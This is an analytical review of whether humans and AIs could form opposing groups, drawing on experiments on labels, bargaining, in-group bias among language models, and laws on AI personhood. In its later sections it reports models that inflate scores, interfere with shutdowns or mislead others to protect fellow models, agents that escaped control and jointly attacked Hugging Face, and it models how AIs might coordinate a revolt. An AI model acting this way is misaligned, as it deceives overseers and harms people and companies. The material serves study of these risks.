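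The result was weaker than it looked. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the experiment online with 463 people. Shirt colours again reduced sorting by race, but the reduction was only 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the two original versions. David Pietraszewski then noticed a design flaw that had gone unnoticed in more than a thousand papers citing the experiment. The teams were racially mixed in both conditions, so the experiment had tested the effect of adding shirt colours, not teams.

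Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct...*, added the missing comparison between students who were given teams and students who weren't. Some of the 396 students saw the same faces and shirts as the others, but with sentences that gave no hint of teams. They sorted the speakers strongly by race (0.75). When students learned that the speakers belonged to rival teams, the effect of race fell to 0.53 for football and 0.49 for basketball. It fell to about zero in a version that kept the shirt colours visible during the memory test, but students could then match sentences to shirts, which probably exaggerated the drop. Sorting by sex changed much less. It was 0.80 without teams and between 0.62 and 0.82 in the three versions with teams.

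Sorting by race can weaken even when the teams are not enemies. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) replaced rival teams with charity groups whose members cooperated peacefully. Although all the speakers wore identical grey shirts, sorting by race fell by almost half when the speakers were men and disappeared when they were women.

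If people sort humans from AIs in the way they sort by race, the distinction should fade wherever humans and AIs visibly work together in mixed teams, even if the teams aren't competing. But the distinction may work more like sex, and people would then keep noticing which colleagues were AIs. Whichever team a colleague is on, knowing that it is an AI helps predict how fast it will answer, whether it will get tired and whether it can do physical work. These experiments also measured what people remembered about strangers after a few minutes, and didn't test whether people would help or harm anyone.

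### The price of an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it and keeping to that agreement for ten seconds. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and steadily fell to nothing over two minutes. The groups played ten rounds, and the researchers paid out one of them, picked at random.

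Every player was human, but the researchers labelled each one "Human" or "AI". Players saw their opponents' labels on a screen but not their own. Any difference in how people treated players with different labels must therefore have come from the labels, not from how an AI bargains.

In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned £0.725 per round on average, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players with the Human label. The difference began with the opening offers. Players with the Human label who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

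Most people were willing to make a deal with an apparent AI, as long as it accepted less. Players with the AI label joined the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others. Smaller shares in the deals they did join accounted for 71% of the gap in earnings. Even when all three players agreed to a division, the one who appeared as an AI tended to get less. By contrast, when Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues earlier used the same kind of game to study gender, they found that women earned less mainly because other players left them out.

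All three players were included in 58% of agreements, so there was less exclusion than one would expect from Fearon's argument about excluding outsiders. Two players can take everything and leave the third with nothing, and the label offers an obvious way to choose whom to leave out. Players who made two-person deals kept about the same amount with a partner labeled AI (5.4 of the 12 points) as with one labeled Human (5.3), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

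Players still somewhat preferred Humans as partners. When players with the Human label faced one opponent of each kind, 62.9% of their two-person deals were with the Human. For players with the AI label in the same position, the figure was 52.8%. Loyalty among AIs cannot explain the lower figure, because the players with the AI label were humans who did not know that others saw them as AIs.

The two figures differ because a two-person deal requires both players to choose each other. In a group with two Humans and one AI, each Human sees one opponent of each kind, so if both prefer a Human, they choose each other. In a group with two AIs and one Human, the player labeled Human sees only AIs. Both of the others may want a deal with that player, but only one can have it. The published counts imply that the two Humans made roughly 46% of the two-person deals in the first kind of group, compared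 with 33% expected by chance, and that the two AIs made roughly 31% of those in the second kind, which is close to chance.

This arithmetic also helps to explain why the AI label cost the most in groups where it was rare. The gap was £0.223 per round in groups of two Humans and one AI, and £0.117 in groups of two AIs and one Human. A lone outsider faces two people who may prefer each other. If real AIs were treated the same way, they would lose the most early on, when there were few of them.

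Players' beliefs about the AI's role made little difference. The researchers told some groups that AI agents might be playing on their own account, and others that people might have handed their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second. A test narrowly failed to show that the two gaps were equivalent (p = 0.051), so a modest difference remains possible. But people clearly still discounted an AI when they believed a human would receive its earnings, which matters for anyone who bargains through an AI.

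Godazgar and colleagues cannot tell why players offered AIs less. Some players may have thought that an AI deserved less, and others that it would accept less, as a buyer might offer less to a seller who seems hurried. Only the first motive resembles taking sides. About 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AIs were real, and the sample came from one country.

### Why the label sometimes makes no difference

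Two of the same researchers had found no effect of an AI label in an earlier experiment. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of three, each with a simple computer program as a fourth player. They told some groups that the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four. Each token in the pot returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the person who gave it, so each player was tempted to keep their tokens and let the others contribute.

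Contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 4. People gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round, to the same extent with either label. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what they had been told about the group, but excluding them did not reveal an effect.

Mutzner and colleagues attribute this to the limited information players had. After each round, the screen showed the group's total but not who had given what. The program gave everything in some groups, gave nothing in others, and copied the group's average in the rest, but these differences had no significant effect on what people contributed. If players could not tell whether the fourth member was generous or selfish, they had no behaviour to associate with its label.

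Players also had no way to single out the AI. The pot benefited all four players equally, so anyone who wanted to give the AI less had to give two humans less as well. But in the bargaining game, each proposal stated what each opponent would get, so a player could take a point from an AI and give it to a human.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority may also have weakened the label's effect. The later bargaining experiment counts against this as a general rule, since the penalty there was largest when Humans outnumbered AIs. In an economy, a tax that pays for roads is like the common pot, while hiring, lending and dividing a company's profits let people single out individual AIs for different treatment.

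Knowing that a partner is an AI can also change how people respond to its good behaviour. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The researchers varied whether the partner was a human or a bot, and which of the two they said it was. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) report in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. Yasseri and colleagues think people may expect a machine to cooperate yet feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

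### Shared culture and friendly faces

People might treat a machine more like a human if they share something else with it, such as a culture. To test this, de Melo and Terada (2019, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*) had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants saw their partner as a virtual face typical of one of the two countries, and believed the face represented either a human or an autonomous machine. The partner was always a computer program that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

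Participants cooperated with supposed humans 41% of the time and with supposed machines 34% of the time when the face came from the other culture, but there was no significant difference when it came from their own. De Melo and Terada conclude that a shared culture can offset the bias against machines. This is what one would expect if cross-cutting ties soften divisions.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study analysed the two sets of pairings separately, and a significant gap in one but not the other does not show that the two gaps differ. The gap with foreign faces was also only just significant (p = 0.042), and part of it may have come from unusual generosity towards foreign humans. When the faces showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate more with humans from the other culture than with humans from their own, perhaps because they did not want to seem prejudiced.

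As with teams and race, a direct sign of whose side someone was on mattered more than category: facial expressions had a larger effect than whether a partner was foreign or a machine. Some partners looked happy after both players had cooperated and regretful after exploiting the participant. Others showed the opposite expressions. Participants cooperated with friendly foreign faces 45% of the time and with hostile ones 29% of the time, although both kinds of partner played by the same rule. When a foreign face was friendly, participants no longer treated machines significantly worse than humans.

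That should somewhat encourage anyone who hopes for coalitions of humans and AIs, but the program's remorse was fake. People who use such signs to decide whom to trust could ally with an AI that doesn't have the feelings it shows.

### Whether robots bring humans together

For humanity to act as one side, people would have to care more about their difference from AIs and less about their differences from each other. The meta-contrast ratio suggests how the first change could lead to the second. For example, a Hindu and a Muslim who seem very different when compared only with each other may seem much alike when a machine is part of the comparison.

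*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. People who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human outsiders. Participants reminded of the rise of robot workers expressed less prejudice and were more willing to accept people from other groups as leaders or family members. In a simulated economy, they also set more equal wages for members of different groups. A stronger sense that all humans belong together seemed to explain the change.

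Losing a job to a robot affects people much more than thinking about robots does. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries and found that those more exposed to automation gave more support to the radical right, whose parties campaign heavily against immigration. Someone whose wages fall can blame an employer, a government or foreigners, and there are already political parties that take up each of these complaints. Jackson, Castelo and Gray acknowledge that automation may sometimes worsen tensions between human groups. Their experiments show that AIs can make people think of themselves more readily as "we humans", at least for a short time, but not that this would outweigh nationality in a war, when each country's own AIs would be helping to defend it.

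### Laws against AI personhood

Laws can separate humans from AIs more firmly than any label on a screen. A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and a few American states have passed laws to prevent AIs from becoming legal persons too. In 2022, Idaho denied personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather. These legislators seem to have had campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals in mind as much as AI.

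Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*, a post in the newsletter *Human-AI Mutuality*, counts a dozen states where legislators have introduced "exclusion bills" of this kind. Many bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of political interest than of AIs' legal rights.

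The same post describes the Pro-Human AI Declaration of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Declaration states that "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood." It has no legal force, but it is a small example of humans who agree on almost nothing else taking a common position on AIs.

People can oppose legal personhood for AIs without opposing AIs themselves. If an AI could be sued in its own name, its maker might use it to escape blame, leaving victims with a claim against something that owned nothing. People who support a ban on AI personhood for this reason want to protect the public from AI companies, but the resulting law still separates humans from AIs.

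Utah's ban on legal personhood for AIs separates them from humans regardless of what any particular AI does. An AI that exposed other AIs' plot against humans would have the same legal status as the plotters. A government that wanted one model's help against others could still promise it property or protection, but the model could not go to court if the government broke its word. Such a ban therefore weakens one way humans might win individual AIs over. If AIs wanted legal rights at all, it would also give them a shared demand.

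In other ways, a ban ties AIs to particular humans. An AI that cannot own a data center has to use one owned by a person or company, and may lose access to it if the owner goes bankrupt. Laws also differ between countries. If one country recognised AIs as persons and its rival did not, AIs that cared about their legal status would have reason to favour the first, and the humans there would gain allies.

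In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar propose a different dividing line. As *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* explains, it depends on two capacities that John Rawls attributed to persons. The first is a sense of justice, the ability to propose fair terms and keep to them even when that is to one's disadvantage. The second is the ability to have aims of one's own and a view of what makes a life good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any present AI has both, but they argue that an AI with both would be owed justice even if it felt nothing. Under their test, some AIs could count as members of society while others remained tools, so the law would distinguish between AIs as well as between AIs and humans.

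They would not give such an AI ordinary citizenship, because it could split into identical copies, merge again or return to an earlier saved version, and nobody knows how many votes it should then have. They suggest a new legal category instead, and leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or have two linked by a kind of treaty. With two, AIs might acquire their own courts and representatives. If Lipset and Rokkan were right that political differences last once organisations form around them, an arrangement meant to be fair to AIs could entrench the division more deeply than a ban would.

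## What AI systems share, and whether they act as a group

A law or a label can put all AIs in one category even if none of them know about it. Whether they would side with one another depends on what they would gain together, whether they know this, and whether they are ready to act on it.

Karl Marx made the same distinction between shared structural interest and group consciousness in writing about workers. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he wrote that large-scale industry had given masses of people a common situation and common interests. They were already a class in relation to their employers, but they became a class "for itself" only by uniting in a struggle.

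In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Marx described French smallholders as only partly a class. Millions of them lived in the same conditions, but each family worked its own plot and had little to do with the others. Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack. They could not defend their interests in their own name, so they looked to a strong ruler to do it for them.

Like the smallholders, most AI instances share a situation but have no contact with each other. Thousands of copies of a model may answer thousands of customers at the same moment, all of them subject to retraining. Many stop when their task ends and leave no memory of it, so any lasting group consciousness would have to be in the weights or in records that later instances read. But AIs could unite much faster than peasants, because copies begin with the same dispositions and a developer can put them in contact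 in an afternoon by connecting them to a common message board.

### Which interests AIs have in common

Avoiding shutdown and retraining is the most plausible interest for AIs to share, but how widely they share it depends on their goals. The model in the earlier example wants to prove as many theorems as possible. Stopping one instance would barely affect that goal, since other copies would carry on. Retraining is a more serious threat because it changes the weights that all later instances run on, so every instance of the model has an interest in avoiding it. For an instance that cares only about finishing its current task, an interruption would defeat its goal, but retraining next week would not.

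Shutting down one family of AI models may benefit another. If a company retires a model whose goal is to prove theorems and gives its chips to a model whose goal is to raise the share price, the second model is better off. All AIs might still have an interest in ending humans' power to shut AIs down, but they have no common interest in preventing each particular shutdown. A model threatened more by its rivals than by its developer may not even have an interest in ending that power, because it would be safer if somebody could switch the rivals off. And a model whose developer approves of its goals has little to lose from retraining.

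Legal standing would help an AI that wants to own property or enforce a contract over many years. An instance that runs for an hour has no use for either, although its model family might. A model that wants only to serve its owner can already get what it needs through the owner's rights. Legal standing could also divide AIs if a law granted it to only some of them, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test would.

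Access to resources is the weakest candidate for a shared interest among AIs. All AIs run on compute and would gain if humans gave AIs as a whole more of it, but a chip running one model is not available to another, so their need for compute makes them rivals.

### From a common position to joint action

Even if many AIs would gain from the end of human control, they could act together only if each recognised the others as AIs and saw itself as part of the same group. Each would also have to care what happens to the others, or at least see an advantage in helping them, and expect them to help in return.

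Any of these conditions can fail. An AI that reads a message from a supplier may not know whether a person or a program wrote it. Even if it knows, it may identify more with its job as a bank's fraud investigator than with being an AI. An AI can class itself with other AIs and still be indifferent to them, as motorists can be to one another. And an AI that would gain from a revolt may stay out because it expects the others to betray it.

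The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who know they share an interest often do nothing about it, because each would benefit from success without contributing. Suppose 1,000 AIs each value freedom from human control at 100 units. A revolt by all of them has a 50% chance of success, and each participant contributes an equal part of that chance, or 0.05 percentage points. By joining, an AI raises its expected benefit by only 0.05 units. If the risk of discovery adds an expected loss of 1 unit, the AI does better to stay out.

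Copies of one model may avoid this problem. If all 1,000 are copies that will decide alike, each can reason that if it joins, the rest will too. It then compares 50 units with 1, and joins. Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should reason this way, and the argument works only if the copies are in similar situations. But it suggests that joint action is easier within a model family than between families.

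### A shared taste in prose

Some models favour text by other AIs even when nobody tells them who wrote it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They asked models to recommend one of two identical products to a client, one described by a human and the other by a model.

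In the fuller version that appeared in 2025, five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, then chose between those descriptions and human-written ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the researchers' public records. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

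The human judges are an important control, because models might just write better than people. That explanation does not fit the results for products. It may fit the results for papers, because in the 2024 version, research assistants who did not know who had written each abstract also preferred GPT-4's to the human ones 60% of the time.

Loyalty would be a plausible explanation if each model liked its own text best. Żatuchin tested this by measuring how much more often a model chose its own text than would be expected from that text's popularity with all the models and the model's general liking for AI-written text. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Of the 120 possible ways to pair the five judges with the five writers, 17 produced an extra preference at least as large as the true pairing did. The test would very probably have detected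 a real preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2.

Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result is relevant to his business, but anyone can recompute it from the public counts. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Only one pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came from the same developer, and those two favored each other's text slightly less than expected.

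Other experiments have found that models favour answers from other models in their own family. In one by Awuni and colleagues (2026), included in Żatuchin's review of this research, models from four families judged other models' answers. They gave answers from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of medical answers with physicians' and found advantages of 6.6 and 11.5 points within the GPT and Gemma families. But Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

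Much of this favouritism seems to come from style. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half by rewriting all the answers in one style. Two studies that Żatuchin cites, by Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025), also found that models could not consistently recognise their own work when asked.

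AIs that share a preference for AI-written text can harm humans even without any loyalty to each other. If AIs do most of the buying and hiring, people who write their own applications may lose to people who use a model. Laurito and colleagues describe the cost of using one as a possible tax on taking part in the market. People who can afford it can easily get around the bias by asking an AI to rewrite their text. Laurito and colleagues also consider a future in which only AI agents have access to the best models. Humans could then no longer match the preferred style, and the same bias would separate them from AIs much more sharply.

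### What models do with group labels

A model that cannot tell who wrote a text may still react to a label. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, such as which of several lines matches another in length. Each model then saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when the prompt described both the model and the participants as AIs, and 11.8% when it described the participants as humans. The 11.8% and 13.3% rates are not significantly different.

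Models therefore gave extra weight to AIs without clearly discounting humans, but they did discount other groups. When the seven participants were supposedly GPT models, a model from another family followed them only 6.9% of the time, less often than models followed humans. Models assigned to an arbitrary "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people. Alternatively, models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case labelling them as human would change little. Either way, the effects were far smaller than in people. In the template for the study, a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, 32% of people conformed when groups played no part, 58% conformed to their own group, and 8% conformed to a rival group.

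People usually stop following a wrong majority once one dissenter gives the right answer. But when a member of the other group gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time on average across the three kinds of group. If AIs in a mixed team had agreed on a mistake, a human's correction might make them more likely to stick to it, although this effect was smallest when the two groups were humans and AIs. When the researchers asked models to reason before answering, most of the effects of group labels were no longer significant. Many agents that do serious work reason in this way, so the results without reasoning probably overstate how much group labels would affect them.

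Labels also affect whom models work with. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into groups. In one game, the group had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority. In another, it had to vote members out one at a time until few were left. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, so no agent gained by favouring its own family. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

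The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how closely the clusters matched model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents did not know one another's families, compared with 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and 0.55 to 0.76 in the exclusion game when they did.

These clusters formed because of the labels, not because related models think alike. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be labelled as a Gemma among other Gemmas, the clusters followed the false labels. Clusters also formed when the labels were arbitrary colours. Across the experiments, visible labels reduced the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

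This may be an attempt to coordinate rather than tribal loyalty. An election with no best candidate is a coordination problem, and a visible label is a convenient way to guess how others will vote. As in Fearon's game, members may support a category because they expect others to support it. This strategy failed more often than ignoring the labels would have, but agents could have adopted it without valuing their own family's success.

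Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, found a similar effect of labels inside a model. They had a language model read descriptions of several agents, and measured how much its internal representation of one agent revealed about its representation of another. When the labels and the described interactions implied different teams, the representations mostly followed the labels. This result describes how a model represents groups it reads about and doesn't show whom it would help.

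Since arbitrary colours can split a group of AIs, the label "AI" could presumably unite one. But it cannot divide a group whose members are all AIs. Del Giudice and colleagues studied groups with no humans, so the visible difference between members was model family. If self-categorization theory applies to models, the label "AI" should matter most when humans are present for comparison, and model family should matter most when every participant is an AI.

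### Where an "AI" identity could come from

Operators can assign an identity to an instance through its instructions. A company might tell one copy of a model that it is Grace, a loyal employee of the bank, while another company tells a second copy that it is one AI in a collective of AIs. The two copies would then have different groups to side with, even though they run on the same weights. Operators can easily change identities assigned this way. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding agents' model families from one another.

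Training data could give AI systems an identity that is harder to remove. Models learn from novels about robot revolts, news reports about AI, and forum posts on whether AIs deserve rights. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) showed in *Social Priors* that such material can change how a model treats a group. They further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of artificial articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. All the copies read about the same tasks, but in one version most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

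The researchers then had the models play a trust game. A player starts with $10 and sends any part of it to a partner. The amount is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. After seeing ten exchanges in which a person had kept almost everything, models that had read about helpful users still sent that person $4.30 on average. Models that had read about exploitative users sent $0.08. These same models sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so they were not simply unwilling to send money.

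The trained models were most distrustful of the group they had read about. After ten exchanges with a generous partner, they sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a person described as a regular user of AI assistants. A second model, OLMo, also sent strangers less money after the same training, but did not show all the same patterns. The training shifted beliefs about users even when documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the text.

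Models that came to distrust people also became less trusting of other AIs. Those that had read about exploitative users expected less money back from other AI agents than those that had read about helpful users. When Kumar and colleagues put one of the distrustful models in a group with four other agents to manage a shared resource, the group exhausted the resource in all 15 trials, and the model privately planned each time to mislead the others. Reading that humans are selfish seems to have made the model a worse partner in general. A human-AI divide would need training that made models distrust humans but trust one another.

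### Whether models protect other models

An AI could show that it values other AIs by protecting them even when this conflicts with its instructions. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Kahn reports on a test of this by researchers at two Californian universities. They told models to assess or manage another model at a fictional company, in cases where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown.

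All seven models tested, which were GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three models from Chinese developers, sometimes tried to prevent another model from being shut down. Some inflated the other model's scores or interfered with the shutdown, and some behaved better when they thought humans were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. The models came from at least five developers, so the tendency is not limited to one model family.

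It is less clear that the models were siding with AIs as such. They protected both models they had cooperated with and models they had quarrelled with, but they protected the first group much more. This resembles loyalty to colleagues at least as much as loyalty to a category. Researchers could separate the two by replacing the threatened model with a human employee whose job is at risk. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team had not yet tested this. If models protected the human just as readily, they would be showing a general reluctance to let anyone come to harm, which would make them unlikely to join other AIs against humans.

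The researchers listed several possible causes, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preserving models. A story about a doomed colleague at a company called OpenBrain could prompt a model to act out a familiar plot. Kahn notes that Anthropic's published principles for Claude commit the company to preserving the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is a serious matter.

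In earlier tests, models had seemed to try to save themselves, but researchers at Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that this behaviour almost vanished when the instructions did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Song said that her team's instructions had not stressed this, so the same explanation probably does not apply to her results.

For a company that uses one AI to supervise another, it matters little why the supervisor favours the other AI, because its reports are unreliable either way. The reason matters more for predicting alliances. If the AI is role-playing, whom it sides with would depend on the story. If it is loyal to colleagues, it would side with those it had worked with, including humans. Only a preference for AIs as such would reliably produce a human-AI divide.

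An experiment would also have to vary which company made the threatened model, to separate loyalty to a model's own family from loyalty to AIs in general. A Gemini model that saved other Gemini models but not a GPT model would be dangerous as a supervisor of Gemini models, but still useful for supervising models from other companies.

### Expecting the same in return

Even an AI that doesn't care about others may cooperate if it expects them to reciprocate, and it might expect this most from a copy of itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models react to that prospect. Two models played 20 rounds of a common-pot game like the one in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment. Each player received 10 points per round, and each point put in the pot returned 0.8 points to both players.

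The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent, and told others, falsely, that they were playing a copy of themselves. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, all four models gave less to a supposed copy than to another AI agent. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less per round, Qwen3 gave 2.8 less and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 0.4 less. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to give more to a supposed copy when they had instructions to maximise their own payoff and the other player did not.

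A model might expect a copy to have the same instructions. A selfish player could then expect its partner to see the advantage of mutual cooperation, but it is harder to explain why a public-spirited player would become less generous. In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons. Most of the differences shrank to less than one point and some changed direction, which would be surprising if they came from a model's loyalty to its copies.

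The game also included no humans, so giving more to a copy than to an unknown AI would be evidence of family loyalty but not of a preference for AIs over people. A human-AI divide depends on whether a model expects more from a stranger's AI than from a human it has worked with. An experiment with copies, unknown AIs and humans as partners could test this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills acted together outside its control. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the outside world, but between 11 and 13 July many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and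 files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Del Giudice and colleagues note that the agents started independently and organised roles and tasks that no human had designed. According to Soffer and colleagues, the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", pressed one another to follow the group's norms, and praised those who sacrificed themselves for it. If the agents' language reflects their behaviour, they considered themselves a group and expected its members to make sacrifices.

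But the group consisted only of agents from one developer that faced the same evaluation, not of AIs in general. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the scoring worked. They broke human rules and harmed a company run by humans because these kept them from that information. This motive gave them no reason to spare another developer's AIs in the same position. Slave soldiers, too, often felt loyal to their cohort. Loyalty to those who share one's training and task can set one group of AIs against everyone else, including other AIs.

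The scale of the attack still counts against Barnett's argument that conspiracies are hard to organise. That argument is weakest for closely related agents like the ones in this attack, which were easy to recruit. A common task and a way to exchange messages were enough to recruit them, without any grievance against humans or interest in escaping shutdown.

Some of this may not have been a coalition in the strict sense. Berg and colleagues point out that agents can behave alike because they have the same training, instructions or rewards, without influencing one another. Some of the 700 might have attacked the same target even if alone. But common training cannot by itself explain how agents that started separately divided up the work, because that required communication.

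The behavior of the roughly 500 agents that did not join is harder to interpret. Refusals by agents that had read the invitation would be evidence that even closely related AIs can stay out of a plot, but agents that never read it provide no evidence about loyalty. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that AIs will report on one another.

### Moltbook and borrowed solidarity

Talk of solidarity among AIs became public in January 2026 with the opening of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are supposed only to watch. Within days, journalists and researchers were sharing posts in which agents complained about their owners, founded a religion and proposed languages that humans could not read. These posts may not be evidence of group consciousness among AIs, even though they look like it when read literally. The security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people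 controlled the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site did not check whether an AI had written a post.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software behind many of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts fairly regularly, and an owner's intervention makes the timing less regular. Li traced six episodes that had attracted wide attention. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested that a human was prompting them.

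The timing of an agent's posts can reveal when its owner steps in, but not whether the owner told it from the start to play a rebel. Even without such an instruction, a model on a forum for AIs may imitate how AIs talk in the stories it learned from. An agent that calls for unity but does nothing when its owner deletes another agent has not shown solidarity.

The posts could still matter later, whoever wrote them, if developers train models on them. Kumar and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about people who use AI with only a small proportion of documents. They did not test whether posts by supposed AIs can make a model identify with other AIs. If they can, posts written in 2026 by humans posing as rebellious machines could make later models more likely to side with other AIs.

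## Coalitions of humans and AIs along states, firms and model families

AIs without any group consciousness could still go to war with one another. Barnett expects this to happen, with humans on both sides. He thinks AIs will have conflicts of their own, as humans do, and does not predict that they will join today's human quarrels along the usual lines.

A critic who discussed this forecast with Barnett accepted much of it, agreeing that a rogue AI (one that has escaped its developer's control) would probably look for human allies, and that the humans who opposed it would use their own AIs. But the critic argued that those AIs might be misaligned too and hardly care which side won, so the coalition against the rogue AI could be much weaker than it looked.

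The critic gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. The critic blamed misalignment, because the escape would not have happened if developers could easily build AIs that did what they intended. Resolving all human conflicts would also solve the problem, because the AI would have nobody to ally with, but that may be much harder. Barnett replied that such an AI is simply aligned with North Korea, and that an AI that serves the United States poses the same problem for North Koreans. In his view, wars mostly come from the breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace, since agents with conflicting values can live under one set of laws.

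Part of this disagreement is about the word "misaligned". An AI that deserts the people it should serve is misaligned, even if it suits its new host well. But calling it misaligned doesn't settle who would fight whom, because misalignment explains why the AI left but not why another group of humans would take it in. That happens because humans are rivals.

### Whether humans would close ranks

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree not to undercut one another. Humans would form a cartel against rogue AIs if everyone refused to work for the AIs, sell them chips or shelter them. Barnett's critic thought the basic question was how far humans would do this rather than ally with different groups of AIs. Existing conflicts between human groups make a complete cartel much less likely.

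A cartel of governments, like a large conspiracy, can fail because of a single defector. If each of 190 governments has an independent 1% chance of taking in a rogue AI, there is an 85% chance that at least one will. A government that does so gets all of the AI's help but shares the danger with everyone else. Governments already under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea's, also have less to lose than most.

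A single defection may not matter much, because an AI needs compute and a poor country hosting it would have little. A cartel of the few countries that make or house most advanced chips would have far fewer members to hold together, but it would have to include both the United States and China.

If all governments were sure that a rogue AI would eventually kill its hosts too, none would have a reason to shelter one. But a government that thinks this is only possible might take the risk to avoid losing a war.

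Barnett's forecast does not require AIs to be bad at cooperating with each other. He expects their ability to coordinate to grow gradually and to differ between AIs, and he thinks some will eventually be far better at it than humans. But he thinks humans will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better. If so, humans would have given up control before a perfectly coordinated bloc of AIs could form to take it from them. Until then, he expects law and trade to hold, because even powerful agents usually do better through them than through war.

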